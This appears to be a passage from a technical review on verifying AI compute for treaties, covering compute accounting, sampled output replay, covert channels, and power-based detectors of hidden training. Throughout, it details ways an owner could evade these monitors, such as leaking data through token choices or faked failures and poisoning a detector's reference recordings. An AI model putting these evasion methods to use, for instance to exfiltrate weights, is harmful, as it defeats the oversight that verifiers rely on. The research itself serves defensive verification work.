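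A cap on total output wouldn't help much, because a popular service produces text on the same scale for its customers. The fixed program gives some protection against reinforcement learning because it lets the owner collect answers only from the unchanged model, but the owner can still train on those answers elsewhere. Compartmentalization can only show that the training didn't happen on the recorded machines, so the search for hidden chips has to cover any other machines.

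### Counting what is left over

A secret training run that stays inside one rack and sends nothing out doesn't appear in the traffic, but it does use the chips. Compute accounting subtracts the declared work from what the chips could have done, so the run is left in the unexplained remainder, and the verifier doesn't have to know what it was. Baker and colleagues chose to count computing power because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

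In the simplest version, the verifier counts the hours for which each chip was active. The unexplained remainder is

U = H − D / (P × m)

where H is the total number of active chip-hours, D is the number of operations in the declared work, P is the most operations a chip could do in an hour, and m is the utilisation, the share of that maximum which the declared work actually reached. The verifier can measure H with electricity meters, and can check D by recomputing parts of the declared work. The hard part is m, which ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the skill of the engineers.

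A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. The owner is honest and spends the whole month on declared work at 40% utilisation, which gives about 10²⁵ operations. The verifier doesn't know the true utilisation and has to assume a figure.

| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Chip-hours explained | Unexplained remainder | Share of total |
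|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.20 million | 0 | 0% |
| 45% | 6.40 million | 0.80 million | 11% |
| 50% | 5.76 million | 1.44 million | 20% |
| 60% | 4.80 million | 2.40 million | 33% |

A cautious verifier assumes high utilisation, in case the owner has privately found a faster method. If it assumes 50%, and the meters may be wrong by 1% and the count of declared operations by 2%, the remainder is between 1.25 and 1.63 million chip-hours. These measurement errors are small compared with the uncertainty about utilisation.

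The verifier can't accuse this owner, who has done nothing wrong, so it has to tolerate a remainder of up to 1.63 million. Suppose another owner declares the same work but secretly reaches 50% utilisation. That owner finishes in 5.76 million chip-hours and has 1.44 million left. H, D and U are the same in both cases. At that utilisation, the hidden time is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 4.3 trillion tokens.

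Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by helping honest owners reach the assumed utilisation, perhaps with compensation, and by estimating the best achievable utilisation for each workload more precisely. Unusual patterns in power use might also reveal that an owner has found a faster method. But the margin has to shrink as clusters grow. In the example, a fifth of the cluster is 2,000 chips, which is roughly where Baker and colleagues begin to call an activity large-scale. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a fifth is 20,000, so the verifier would have to explain 98% of the chip-hours to bring the remainder back to 2,000.

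Inference makes the estimate harder. When a model writes a reply one token at a time, the chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory, and its arithmetic units are partly idle. If the verifier assumed a utilisation of 40%, an honest service running at 10% would leave 75% of its chip-hours unexplained. The owner could fill the idle units with agreed dummy calculations, but to leave only 1% of capacity for anything else, the units would have to run at 99% of their maximum, which is more than even the best workloads reach.

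In another version of the accounting, the verifier estimates from physical measurements how many operations the hardware performed, then subtracts the declared ones. Idle units cause no trouble here because they perform no operations, but repeated work does. To save memory, engineers often discard activations during training and recompute them later, which can raise the count from six operations per weight per token to eight. If the verifier doesn't allow for this repetition, a quarter of the operations in an honest training run will be unexplained. Inference normally has no such repetition, so this version suits a treaty that allows only inference, provided that the verifier can measure the operations accurately enough.

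The two approaches are stronger together, because the accounting limits how much secret work the chips can do and compartmentalization limits how far the owner can combine it. Suppose the example cluster consists of racks with 72 chips, and recording devices cover the traffic between racks. Without the recorders, the owner could spend all 1.44 million hidden chip-hours on one model. With them, any run that spreads over several racks has to send terabytes through the recorders, so each secret model has to fit into a single rack. In a month, one rack provides about 52,000 chip-hours, enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on 156 billion tokens instead of 4.3 trillion. The owner could train 27 such models side by side, but getting just one of them out of its rack as 2 MB replies would take 100,000 replies, none of which the committed program could reproduce.

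## What does checking a random sample of outputs guarantee?

The traffic recorders that compartmentalization relies on also make a simpler check possible. The verifier picks some of the recorded outputs at random, and a computer reruns the declared program on their recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same outputs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* summarizes this as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

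### From the cable to the replay

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway sends hashes of the traffic to the verifier over an optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the owner a copy of the signal, so the owner can check that only hashes reach the verifier. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side supplied.

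The gateway also limits the owner's ability to hide messages outside the contents of packets. The sender of a packet can freely choose some of the numbers it carries, such as port numbers. The gateway overwrites these with random numbers that the owner and the verifier generate together, each committing to a number before seeing the other's. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry information too. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the upfront cost of recording this outside traffic at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Recording the much heavier traffic inside the data centre is harder.

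For each output y that the verifier picks, the owner hands over the recorded input x, and the hashes show whether x and y are the originals. The replay then tests whether y = P(x), where P is the declared program, including its weights.

Suppose the declared program cannot reproduce a fraction p of the outgoing records. If the verifier checks k records at random, then

Pr[the verifier finds at least one false record] = 1 − (1 − p)^k

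With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the chance of detection is about 96%. So an owner has more than a 4% chance of passing only if the declared program reproduces at least 99.9% of what left the machine. This extends the earlier correctness guarantee from one output to nearly all of them.

The guarantee still covers only outputs, so the owner in the earlier example who trained a secret model in spare hours would pass every replay. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* acknowledges that recorders at the edge of a data centre don't directly prevent secret work and only keep its results from leaving.

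### Why memory still matters

In July 2026 an online commentator on one verification plan asked why it matters what a rack holds in memory if the verifier checks every bit the rack sends out. A proponent of the plan replied that wiping the memory is a second line of defence, in case some results escape through unmonitored channels or small gaps in the checking.

A model that can never send out an answer is of little use to its owner, but some answers are very small. The result of a month-long experiment with a yes-or-no answer fits in one bit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* considers it probably futile to try to stop every bit, and identifies the main remaining risk as secret work inside the data centre combined with a faint signal about its result.

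The owner might also leave the treaty. As soon as it disconnects the recorders, it can use a secret model stored in memory, which no check on earlier outputs could have revealed. Checking outputs is therefore not enough if the treaty is meant to prevent a state that withdraws from having a head start.

### Cheating that someone will probably notice

Cryptographers usually require that cheating almost never succeed. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed a weaker requirement for companies and governments that would cheat if they could but can't risk being exposed. A protocol may allow a cheater to succeed, as long as the honest parties catch a cheater with at least a known probability ε, called the deterrence factor.

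Like other simulation definitions, theirs compares a real run of the protocol with an ideal one, in which a trusted party does the work. For every feasible test D, it requires

Pr[the honest parties detect the cheater] ≥ ε × |Pr[D(ideal) = 1] − Pr[D(real) = 1]| − μ

where μ is negligible. The difference between the two probabilities measures how much the cheating achieved. Aumann and Lindell tie detection to this difference because a fixed detection rate would be impossible to meet. Someone who cheats in only 1% of runs can't be caught in half of all runs. The protocol must also almost never accuse an honest party, since otherwise a real cheater could blame a malfunction.

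One of their protocols uses locked tables like those in a one-time program. The party who prepares the tables might have encoded the wrong program, so it sends two copies. The other party picks one at random to unlock and inspect, and they use the remaining copy. If one copy is bad, the inspection has a 1/2 chance of catching it, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them inspected, ε = 9/10.

Aumann and Lindell give three versions of the definition. In the weakest, a cheater may look at the other parties' data before deciding whether cheating is worth the risk. In the middle version, the cheater must decide before seeing that data. In the strongest, a cheater who is caught also learns nothing. A sampled audit comes closest to the weakest version, because the owner knows what a secret result is worth before sending it and has already sent it by the time the verifier checks the record.

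A sampled audit's ε also depends on how much the owner falsifies. An audit with a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies 0.1% of the records has only about a one in 100,000 chance of finding a single false record among 300 million. The verifier can therefore promise a useful ε only for cheating above a stated size.

According to *A system overview*, this kind of security deters an owner when the probability of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose twice as much from exposure as it hopes to gain, any detection rate above 50% is enough. If it expects a secret model to give it a decisive lead, even a 96% chance of detection may not deter it. The owner can also build a replica of the whole system and rehearse in private, so the verifier's first chance to notice an attempt comes after the method has already worked many times.

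### How much gets out before detection

The probability of detection depends on the number of samples, not on the total number of records, so auditing even a large service takes little computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) calculates how much for a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models and handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. An average request has 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of reply. Recomputing 3,200 requests on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of the day's computation.

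The sampling rate determines how much data an owner can expect to smuggle out before being caught. Two trillion tokens a day is about 330 million requests, so 3,200 samples cover one request in 104,000. An owner who replaces genuine replies with secret data can expect to send about 104,000 false replies before the verifier finds one. At two bytes per token, those replies hold about 125 MB. Spreading them over several years doesn't help, because each false reply carries the same risk. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each is 8,000 times larger, and the chance of getting all of it out this way undetected is about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰.

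The July 2026 commentary made a similar calculation for zero-knowledge proofs, which need far more computation. Its author had measured that proving one step of inference (producing a single token) took over a million times as long as the step itself. If a data centre sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it can prove 0.001/10⁶ of its steps, or one in 10⁹. The chance that m false steps all go undetected is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^m, which is 37% for a billion false steps and 5% for three billion.

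The author first assumed that each false step could be used to smuggle out one token, a few gigabytes in all, and considered this tolerable. But each step also adds about 30 kB to Kimi K3's cache of stored results, which raised the estimate to tens of terabytes. The author still didn't find this too bad, although 30 TB is enough to hold thirty copies of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, or the whole training state of Kimi K3.

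The larger figure is an upper limit. If the stored results stay inside the rack, the owner has to get the secret out through later tokens. The model computes those tokens correctly from false stored data, so they pass any check that covers only one step. But the owner must find false data that makes the model output the secret, which may be difficult.

The verifier can block this route by requiring proofs of whole conversations, starting from the first prompt. Proof experts whom the plan's proponent consulted said that a proof has to cover every earlier token anyway, so checking one token in a 10,000-token conversation takes about 10,000 times as much computation. The commentary's author questioned whether this was necessary. Even with proofs of whole conversations, if the owner can prove only one conversation in a billion, about a billion false ones can pass before detection is likely. At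 600 tokens each, they could carry 1.2 TB.

### When two answers are both acceptable

All these figures assume that the verifier can tell a false record from a true one. If the verifier accepts several outputs for the same input, the owner can send a message through the choice of output, with two acceptable outputs giving one bit per choice. Taking more samples does not help, because these records all pass, which makes p zero in the formula.

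Language models have two sources of variation. One is deliberate: the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random. The owner can make this repeatable by recording the random seed, the number from which the software derives its choices. The owner must not choose the seed, since they could try many and keep a convenient one. Taking the seed from the gateway's joint coin flips would solve this.

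The other source is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so two honest runs can give slightly different probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one comes next. A verifier who wants to avoid accusing honest owners has to accept either token.

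*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token remain available for leaking data after the seeds are fixed. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 million bits per second. It could leak a 1 TB model in less than three days without creating a false record for the verifier to find.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) measures this leak. The verifier calculates how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts the output. By the usual measure in information theory, a token to which the recomputation gives probability q contains log₂(1/q) unexplained bits, so a token with a probability of 99% contains about 0.015 bits. This allows a more useful guarantee, that the traffic contained what the declared program would have sent plus at most a stated number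 of other bits.

### Only one acceptable message

Cryptographers have faced the same problem in card games. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) wanted to let people play poker over a network without letting two dishonest players signal to each other through the protocol's messages.

The definition of a collusion-free protocol starts from an ideal game in which each player sits in a sealed cage and can communicate only with a trusted dealer. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players can achieve nothing in the real game that they could not achieve in separate cages. The players may agree on a strategy beforehand, learn whatever the moves of the game reveal, and share information afterwards.

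A game from the paper shows the difference. The dealer shows the first player three cards, each red or black at random. The first player publicly guesses the colour of the first card, and the second player guesses the colour of the second. If the first player always guesses correctly, that guess contains no information about the second card, so a caged second player will be right half the time. If the first player can also send one hidden bit, the second player can always be right.

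Lepinski and colleagues moved all the random choices to a stage before the deal, when the players have nothing to tell each other yet. They did this because secure protocols need randomness, and earlier work had proved that hidden messages are impossible to detect whenever the visible messages contain enough of it. After the deal, each player has exactly one acceptable message for each move, and the honest players stop the game if they see any other. Lepinski and colleagues call this verifiable uniqueness. It requires a physical aid, sealed envelopes in the first stage, and they prove that some games have no collusion-free protocol without a private channel of this kind.

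In a data centre, the colluding players are the machine inside and the owner's staff outside. The definition then requires that the staff learn nothing from the traffic beyond what the declared program's replies reveal. This describes the purpose of replay much better than "the outputs are correct". But sampled replay only approximates this requirement, because the verifier checks a small share of the replies after they have left, whereas the honest players in the card game check every message immediately.

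*Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) describes another approach, in which all messages pass through a mediator who adds fresh randomness to destroy any hidden signal. The gateway uses both methods, randomising the packet headers and leaving the contents for replay to check.

Alwen and colleagues also address stopping early, a signal that neither method removes. In a protocol with r rounds, a player who chooses when to quit can send about log r bits. They reduce this to a single bit, which is whether anyone quit at all. The owner of a data centre can similarly send signals by faking hardware failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine failures a day. If the owner chooses where each failure cuts off a reply of up to 8,000 tokens, each failure carries about 13 bits,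 so 96 failures carry roughly 1,200 bits a day. That is far too little to smuggle out a model, but enough to send the results of experiments.

Neither theory covers signals outside the protocol, such as the winks and coughs that Lepinski and colleagues mention. For a data centre, the equivalents are radio emissions, power lines and heat, which only physical monitoring can address.

### Replay that matches every bit

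Cankaya shows that rounding on AI chips is almost never truly random. If it were, verifiable uniqueness would be impossible. Runs gave identical results down to the last bit when they used the same model of chip, software versions, weights, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together). The one exception was certain routines for compressed weights, in which parts of a sum arrive in an unpredictable order. Of the AI models tested, the problem was unavoidable only for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

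So the owner only has to record these conditions. Most of them rarely change, and the batch size, which does, adds just one number per step. The owner doesn't have to slow the service down, whereas one set of routines that make results independent of the batch size reduced throughput by about 20%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, however, reports very little loss with its own.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA chip. For one part of the model Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. At the sampling rate above, the raw arithmetic would need about three server processors, or about 275 with ten times as many samples and much longer conversations. Imitating the rounding multiplies both figures by at least ten, so the verifier would need between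 about 30 and a few thousand processors.

Exact replay also gives some evidence about what the chips did. If the owner secretly adds a request to a batch, the batch grows and the rounding of the other replies may change. This is the one way checking outputs helps with the only-allowed guarantee. The evidence is patchy because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped affecting how the model processed them. Exact replay also can't show what a chip did between batches.

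The imitation also doesn't yet cover one family of proprietary routines that H100s sometimes use for short texts, or cover training, where sums are more often computed in an unpredictable order. Where replay matches every bit, the 0.1 bits per token disappear, and the main remaining ways to get data out through the gateway are the unsampled records and the faked failures.

### Who runs the replay

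The verifier learns most by replaying computations on its own hardware, because it can then see which program and weights the owner used and compare them with the approved list. If this hardware has 1% of the data centre's capacity and runs the owner's software at a tenth of the usual efficiency, the verifier can check one computation in 1,000. The owner can then expect to run only about 1,000 false computations before one is caught.

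But the owner's weights, code and customer conversations all have to enter a machine that the rival built. Strict isolation might limit leaks to about a kilobit per second. At that rate, leaking a 1 TB model would take 250 years, but leaking a 10 kB description of a valuable training trick would take 80 seconds.

If the owner's hardware does the replay, the secrets stay with the owner and the verifier sees only hashes. The verifier has to make sure that the machine receives only the fixed program and the recorded input, since otherwise the machine could return a stored answer. The verifier also can't read the program, so it has to rely on limits such as those of compartmentalization. *A system overview* combines the two arrangements by having both sides supply hardware for the replay inside a sealed facility and compare the results before releasing an agreed statement.

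Zero-knowledge proofs would make the sealed facility unnecessary, and *A system overview* treats them as the fallback until they improve. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier system, FlashProve, that takes 71 to 93 times as long as a model takes to read the same text. With an overhead of 100, a data centre that uses 0.1% of its capacity for proofs could cover one computation in 100,000 instead of one in a billion.

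| Method | What the owner exposes | What the verifier can check | Cost of checking one computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on the verifier's hardware | Weights, code and conversations, inside a sealed facility | That the approved program gave this output | Perhaps 10 times the original |
| Replay on the owner's hardware | Hashes | That some fixed program gave this output, within size limits | About the same as the original |
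| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes and the proof | That a committed program gave this output | From under 100 to over 1,000,000 times the original |

The proofs with lower overhead don't cover the chips' actual arithmetic, which is what required the million-fold overhead. FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which is easier to prove but differs slightly from what the chips compute. The verifier has to tolerate this difference, and the owner can use it to leak information. The July 2026 commentary reports a leak of about 0.3 bits per token for such a version, three times the leak that exact replay is meant to close.

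Song's own system works with that arithmetic and saves effort by checking random parts of each computation. Proving one response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. Checking a proof of that size takes about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet proved that this version hides everything it should.

The system's thresholds are designed for customers who want to know whether they got the model they paid for. At the default setting, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times the resources. The default is enough for a customer, because swapping in a cheaper model usually makes nearly the whole computation incorrect. Even the 10% limit is too loose for a treaty verifier, because an owner who controls 10% of the tokens in every reply can send out a 1 TB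 model in a few hours from a cluster of 200,000 chips.

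## What do measurements on real chips show about the two guarantees?

Replay can't detect an owner who trains a secret model in spare hours and keeps it on the machine. But the training uses electricity, which a verifier can measure from outside the chip. The verifier can compare that measurement with examples of training and look for anything similar, which tests the nothing-forbidden guarantee. Or it can compare the measurement with a record of the declared work and look for anything different, which tests the only-allowed guarantee. Researchers tried both methods on real chips in 2026.

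### Learning to recognise training

NVIDIA chips report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings to the computer they sit in. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings every second from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They trained a classifier to decide whether each 30-second window of readings came from ML training, and it was right 98.2% of the time.

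The classifier relies heavily on how the readings change over time, because a simpler rule based on the amount of arithmetic per byte moved would not have worked. Training does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it moves, but so did 101 of the 286 non-training set-ups checked on an H100.

The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. At that rate, it would raise about 88 false alarms a day on a chip that does only permitted work. A regulator could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but would then miss more training.

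Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs detected from 0% to 100% of the disguised training, depending on the family. When they added examples of a disguise to the classifier's training data, it detected that disguise every time. But a treaty verifier may face disguises it has no examples of, so they also left one family at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family. It detected 92.2% on average, but 42.6% for the hardest family, which they designed with access to an earlier classifier's inner workings.

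These results assume that the owner can't forge the readings. The readings come from the owner's chips through the owner's software, so the verifier would need tamper-resistant hardware to rely on them.

An external probe avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded five-second traces of the current. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. However, the inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, while a real service also spends much of its time generating replies.

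Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises, each time training the classifier on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48–88% under the hardest. An extra rule, which looks for a brief drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights, raised this to 98–100%. They set the rule's threshold using only ordinary recordings, but they devised the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the method would detect training under a new one. On the four models with reported figures, the disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

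### Recording the declared work instead

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the opposite approach on an H200 with a similar probe. The declared activities were generating text, reading prompts and idling. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of these three activities, with no examples of training.

The detector is an isolation forest, which splits a set of data points at random until each point is on its own. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so a five-second window of current gets a high score if it looks unlike the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of windows in a separate set of recordings of the declared work scored below it. The detector raises an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

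The full collection contains 23.4 hours of current recordings. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained a complete training step, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate day of recordings, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected them all, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson's count of detections includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

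The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28.5 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28.5 minutes, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour while the chip is active.

Kimpson also trained a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's on recordings from the same chip. The table compares the two on the test day.

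| What the chip did | Signature check fitted to declared work | Classifier trained to recognise training |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inference, 0.475 hours | No alarms | 3 alarms |
| Idle, 8.35 hours | 1 alarm | No alarms |
| Undeclared work unrelated to AI, 0.95 hours | In alarm 99.8% of the time | No alarms |
| 188 hidden training episodes | All detected | All detected |

The third row shows how the two guarantees differ in practice. The work was undeclared but not forbidden, and only the signature check flagged it. The signature check also flagged a run that performed every training step but discarded every update, so it never improved a model. An alarm from this check therefore means only that the chip did something undeclared.

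The study doesn't show that the check would catch every kind of undeclared work. All of Kimpson's AI workloads used the same model, with 168 million weights, so we don't know whether the check would detect inference on an unapproved model. The study also covered only one chip, while frontier training uses thousands. None of the disguises it tested adapted to the detector, and it left out the type that had worked best against the two classifiers.

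Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors have to investigate but which doesn't imply a violation. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would have to investigate more than 1,100 an hour.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check depends on two sets of recordings, one for fitting the detector and one for setting the threshold. Kimpson, who calls the two sets the reference, deliberately spoiled them in several ways.

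When both sets contained only text generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

The other kind of failure produces no alarms. Kimpson again fitted the detector to text generation alone, but this time included idle recordings when setting the threshold. The detector scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose to 0.786, from 0.629 with the complete reference. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier who looked only at the alarm log would have thought it was working well.

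An owner could cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the verifier records the reference. The threshold is the score that only 5% of the reference windows exceed, so it rises to the level of the training scores if training makes up 5% of those windows. Adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 used to set the threshold reduced detection of the hardest disguised run from 100% to zero.

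A verifier can look for silent failures by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. But the monitor with 90 seconds of added training would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training. The test therefore has to use training that is as hard to detect as any the owner might be hiding. The verifier needs examples of disguised training to test the detector, even though the signature check doesn't need them to fit it.

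The check also fails silently when the data it is fitted to includes training. After 50 windows of ordinary training were added to the 680 windows of declared work, the check no longer flagged any part of a separate fine-tuning run. Under a treaty that permits some fine-tuning, the verifier would have to include the permitted kind in the fitting data, and the check would then probably accept forbidden fine-tuning that looked similar.

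The verifier also cannot rely on one quick recording. In an exploratory test, a reference recorded during about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the windows when the chip did the same work on other days. Inspectors would have to record over several days and make sure each time that no training was taking place.

Classifiers also need examples of the permitted work. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to the new recordings. The one trained on disguised runs flagged every window of declared prompt reading as training. The one trained only on ordinary work rarely made that mistake, but it missed the hardest disguised run completely. The comparison is rough because Kimpson's version reached 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's data, while the original reached 97%.

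### Timing the chip with puzzles

A verifier can measure a chip's spare capacity instead of identifying the work running on it. Monfared and colleagues developed four such tests. The verifier sends the chip a task and times the answer, which should arrive later if other work is using the same part of the chip.

| Test | What the chip has to do | What the timing depends on | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
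| Hash puzzle | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | Free capacity for parallel work and free memory | On a T4, an older chip, a larger language model caused longer delays than a small one |
| Delay puzzle | Square a number repeatedly, with each step depending on the last | The ordinary arithmetic units | On a T4, times were much steadier than for the hash puzzle, and language models lengthened them |
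| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large tables until a hash of the result falls below a target | The matrix circuits | On an H100, larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory test | Hash data stored on the chip, at random moments | Whether the data is still in the chip's own memory | On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when it was not |

The hash puzzle's solving time is noisy because it depends partly on luck. It follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of 100 solving times therefore varies by about 10%, and reducing this to 1% takes 10,000 puzzles. Diverting a few percent of a chip would be hard to notice without a long series of tests.

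The matrix puzzle combines a timing measurement with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the chip returns C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Recomputing the product would take about n³ multiplications, so the verifier instead picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n². If C is wrong, it passes with a probability of at most 1/2, so five independent rounds reduce the chance to at most 1/32. This bound holds for every possible prover if the arithmetic is exact, but real chips round their results, so the verifier has to accept small differences. The guarantee covers only whether the product is correct. The verifier has to infer from the timing that a particular chip computed it and had little capacity left for anything else.

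None of the four tests can tell allowed work from forbidden work, because an approved model and an unapproved one of the same design and size should cause about the same delay. The tests are most useful for checking a promise that a chip will stay idle. If the chip is running an approved model, the verifier has to know how much delay that model normally causes and check for any extra. Monfared and colleagues leave setting thresholds for this to future work.

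Unlike the memory test, the three puzzles also use noticeable amounts of power and slow down the chip's normal work.

### A detection rate beside a theorem

The December 2025 note's definition requires the verifier to have at least a 99% chance of reporting each prover who does forbidden work. A detection rate measured on a collection of recordings is a much weaker statement, even when it is above 99%.

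If the 188 hidden episodes were a random sample of everything an owner might do, detecting them all would show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses fewer than 1.6%. But an owner chooses a disguise and will pick the one most likely to work. So the average over all disguises matters less than the lowest figure, which for Rahman and Tajdari is 42.6% instead of 92.2%. Write d(P) for the chance of detecting a prover P. Then

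lowest d(P) over all provers ≤ lowest d(P) over tested provers

Testing can therefore show that a detector is inadequate, but it can't establish a minimum for untried disguises. That requires a proof, or at least an argument that covers them all.

Repeating a test also helps a classifier less than it helps a cryptographic test. In the note's memory protocol, each challenge is random and independent, so a prover who can only guess will eventually fail. But a disguise that gets past a classifier in one window may get past it in the next for the same reason.

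*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power use of a whole data centre and tests a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training, in which power rises and falls about once a second. Without any disguise, the method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows. If the windows were independent, a day of such training would set off alarms in about 78 of its 288 windows, compared with about three for an honest owner, and would almost never escape detection. But in the simulation, 13% of such runs escaped for the whole day. With the disguise, small-scale training needed roughly two to four times as much computation to get equally good results.

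A theorem covers disguises that nobody has thought of, but only on machines that satisfy its assumptions. For example, the counting argument for a full memory fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't know about. The December 2025 note gives parameters for a single H100 and leaves out other chips, the links between chips, and the host memory that undermined its 1% allowance.

A measurement does not require such a description. Monfared and colleagues' timings of an H100 included the effects of its caches, drivers and connections, whether or not anyone had thought of them. But those timings apply only to that machine in that configuration, and measurements also miss some physical signals. Kimpson's probe, for example, misses the current that the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board. Neither the theorem nor the probe covers an undeclared second computer in another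 building.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) combined the two approaches in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They measured the physical limits of an A100, a chip two generations older than the newest ones, and then proved what any owner could do within those limits. They asked how much hidden work a power meter can rule out if the verifier already knows that the declared work ran.

The difficulty is that operations don't all cost the same energy. In the number format of the declared work, they measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The verifier has to accept an energy bill based on the higher figure, since an honest owner might run one up. An owner whose declared work costs only 1.10 has the difference left for hidden work, which in another format can cost as little as 0.51. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work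 uses. As a share of the same capacity,

hidden work ≤ the smaller of h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h)

The first limit comes from energy and includes 0.26 for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second comes from time, and its factor of two accounts for the higher speed of the faster format. The worst case occurs when the owner declares 42% of capacity, which makes both limits about 1.16. The meter alone therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to more than the chip's entire normal capacity. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run could.

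Unlike a detection rate, this bound covers every way the owner could schedule the work, including untested disguises. But it is only as reliable as the measured ranges. The researchers could not control the chip's clock speed, and an owner who can control it might find operations that use less than 0.51 picojoules.

The bound falls to 7.1% of capacity if the verifier can observe the clock speed and memory use, rerun the declared work on similar hardware, and assume that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two language-model workloads the researchers measured. A tighter estimate of the chip's idle power lowers it to 5.9%. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use, and without one, rerunning the declared work leaves the bound at about 100%.
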